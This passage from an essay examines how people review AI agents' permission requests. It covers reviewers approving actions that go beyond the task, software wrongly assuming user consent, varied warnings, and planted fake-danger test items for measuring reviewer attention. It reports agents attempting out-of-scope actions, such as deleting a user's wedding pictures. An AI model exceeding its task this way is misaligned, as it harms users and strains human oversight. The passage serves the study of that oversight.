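Sorting requests so that people review fewer of them doesn't guarantee that they will review those carefully. In another of Yan's groups, a model let 8 required actions through and asked people about the other 10, including all 7 that went beyond the task. People still approved those 7 actions 46% of the time.

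It may help to ask users only whether they intended an action, and leave the technical details to the software. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the software had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. The user is the best judge of whether she meant "tidy the archive" to include deleting her wedding pictures.

Varied prompts are meant to stop people from clicking as soon as they recognise the box. In 2018, Anthony Vance and colleagues reported a three-week experiment with permission warnings on phones. People heeded the warnings less over time, but the decline was smaller when the warnings kept changing their appearance. This might carry over to AI approvals, because people can learn the look of any box. But a new colour only gets people to look at a request. It doesn't help them understand a command or reduce the number of interruptions. *Safety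 Nudges* (2026), which studied warnings in chatbot conversations, recommends limiting redundant warnings and giving priority to serious concerns.

Planted test items would make the feedback less lopsided. If the designer added one harmless fake danger a day to the office worker's requests, the worker would see 200 fakes as well as the 40 real dangers. If the worker caught 60% of them, about 13% of rejections would be correct, up from 2.3%, and the screen could point out each missed fake immediately. The designer would also learn the worker's detection rate, which the approval rate doesn't show.

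Test requests have to look like real dangers, and approving one must do nothing. Somebody may still dismiss a real danger as a test. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes using missed items to trigger a break, a change of reviewer or retraining, but warns that employers could turn such monitoring into surveillance. The stakes are lower at home, where a test request could propose deleting the only picture of Grandmother with her eyes open. If the woman approves it, the agent keeps the picture and suggests continuing tomorrow.
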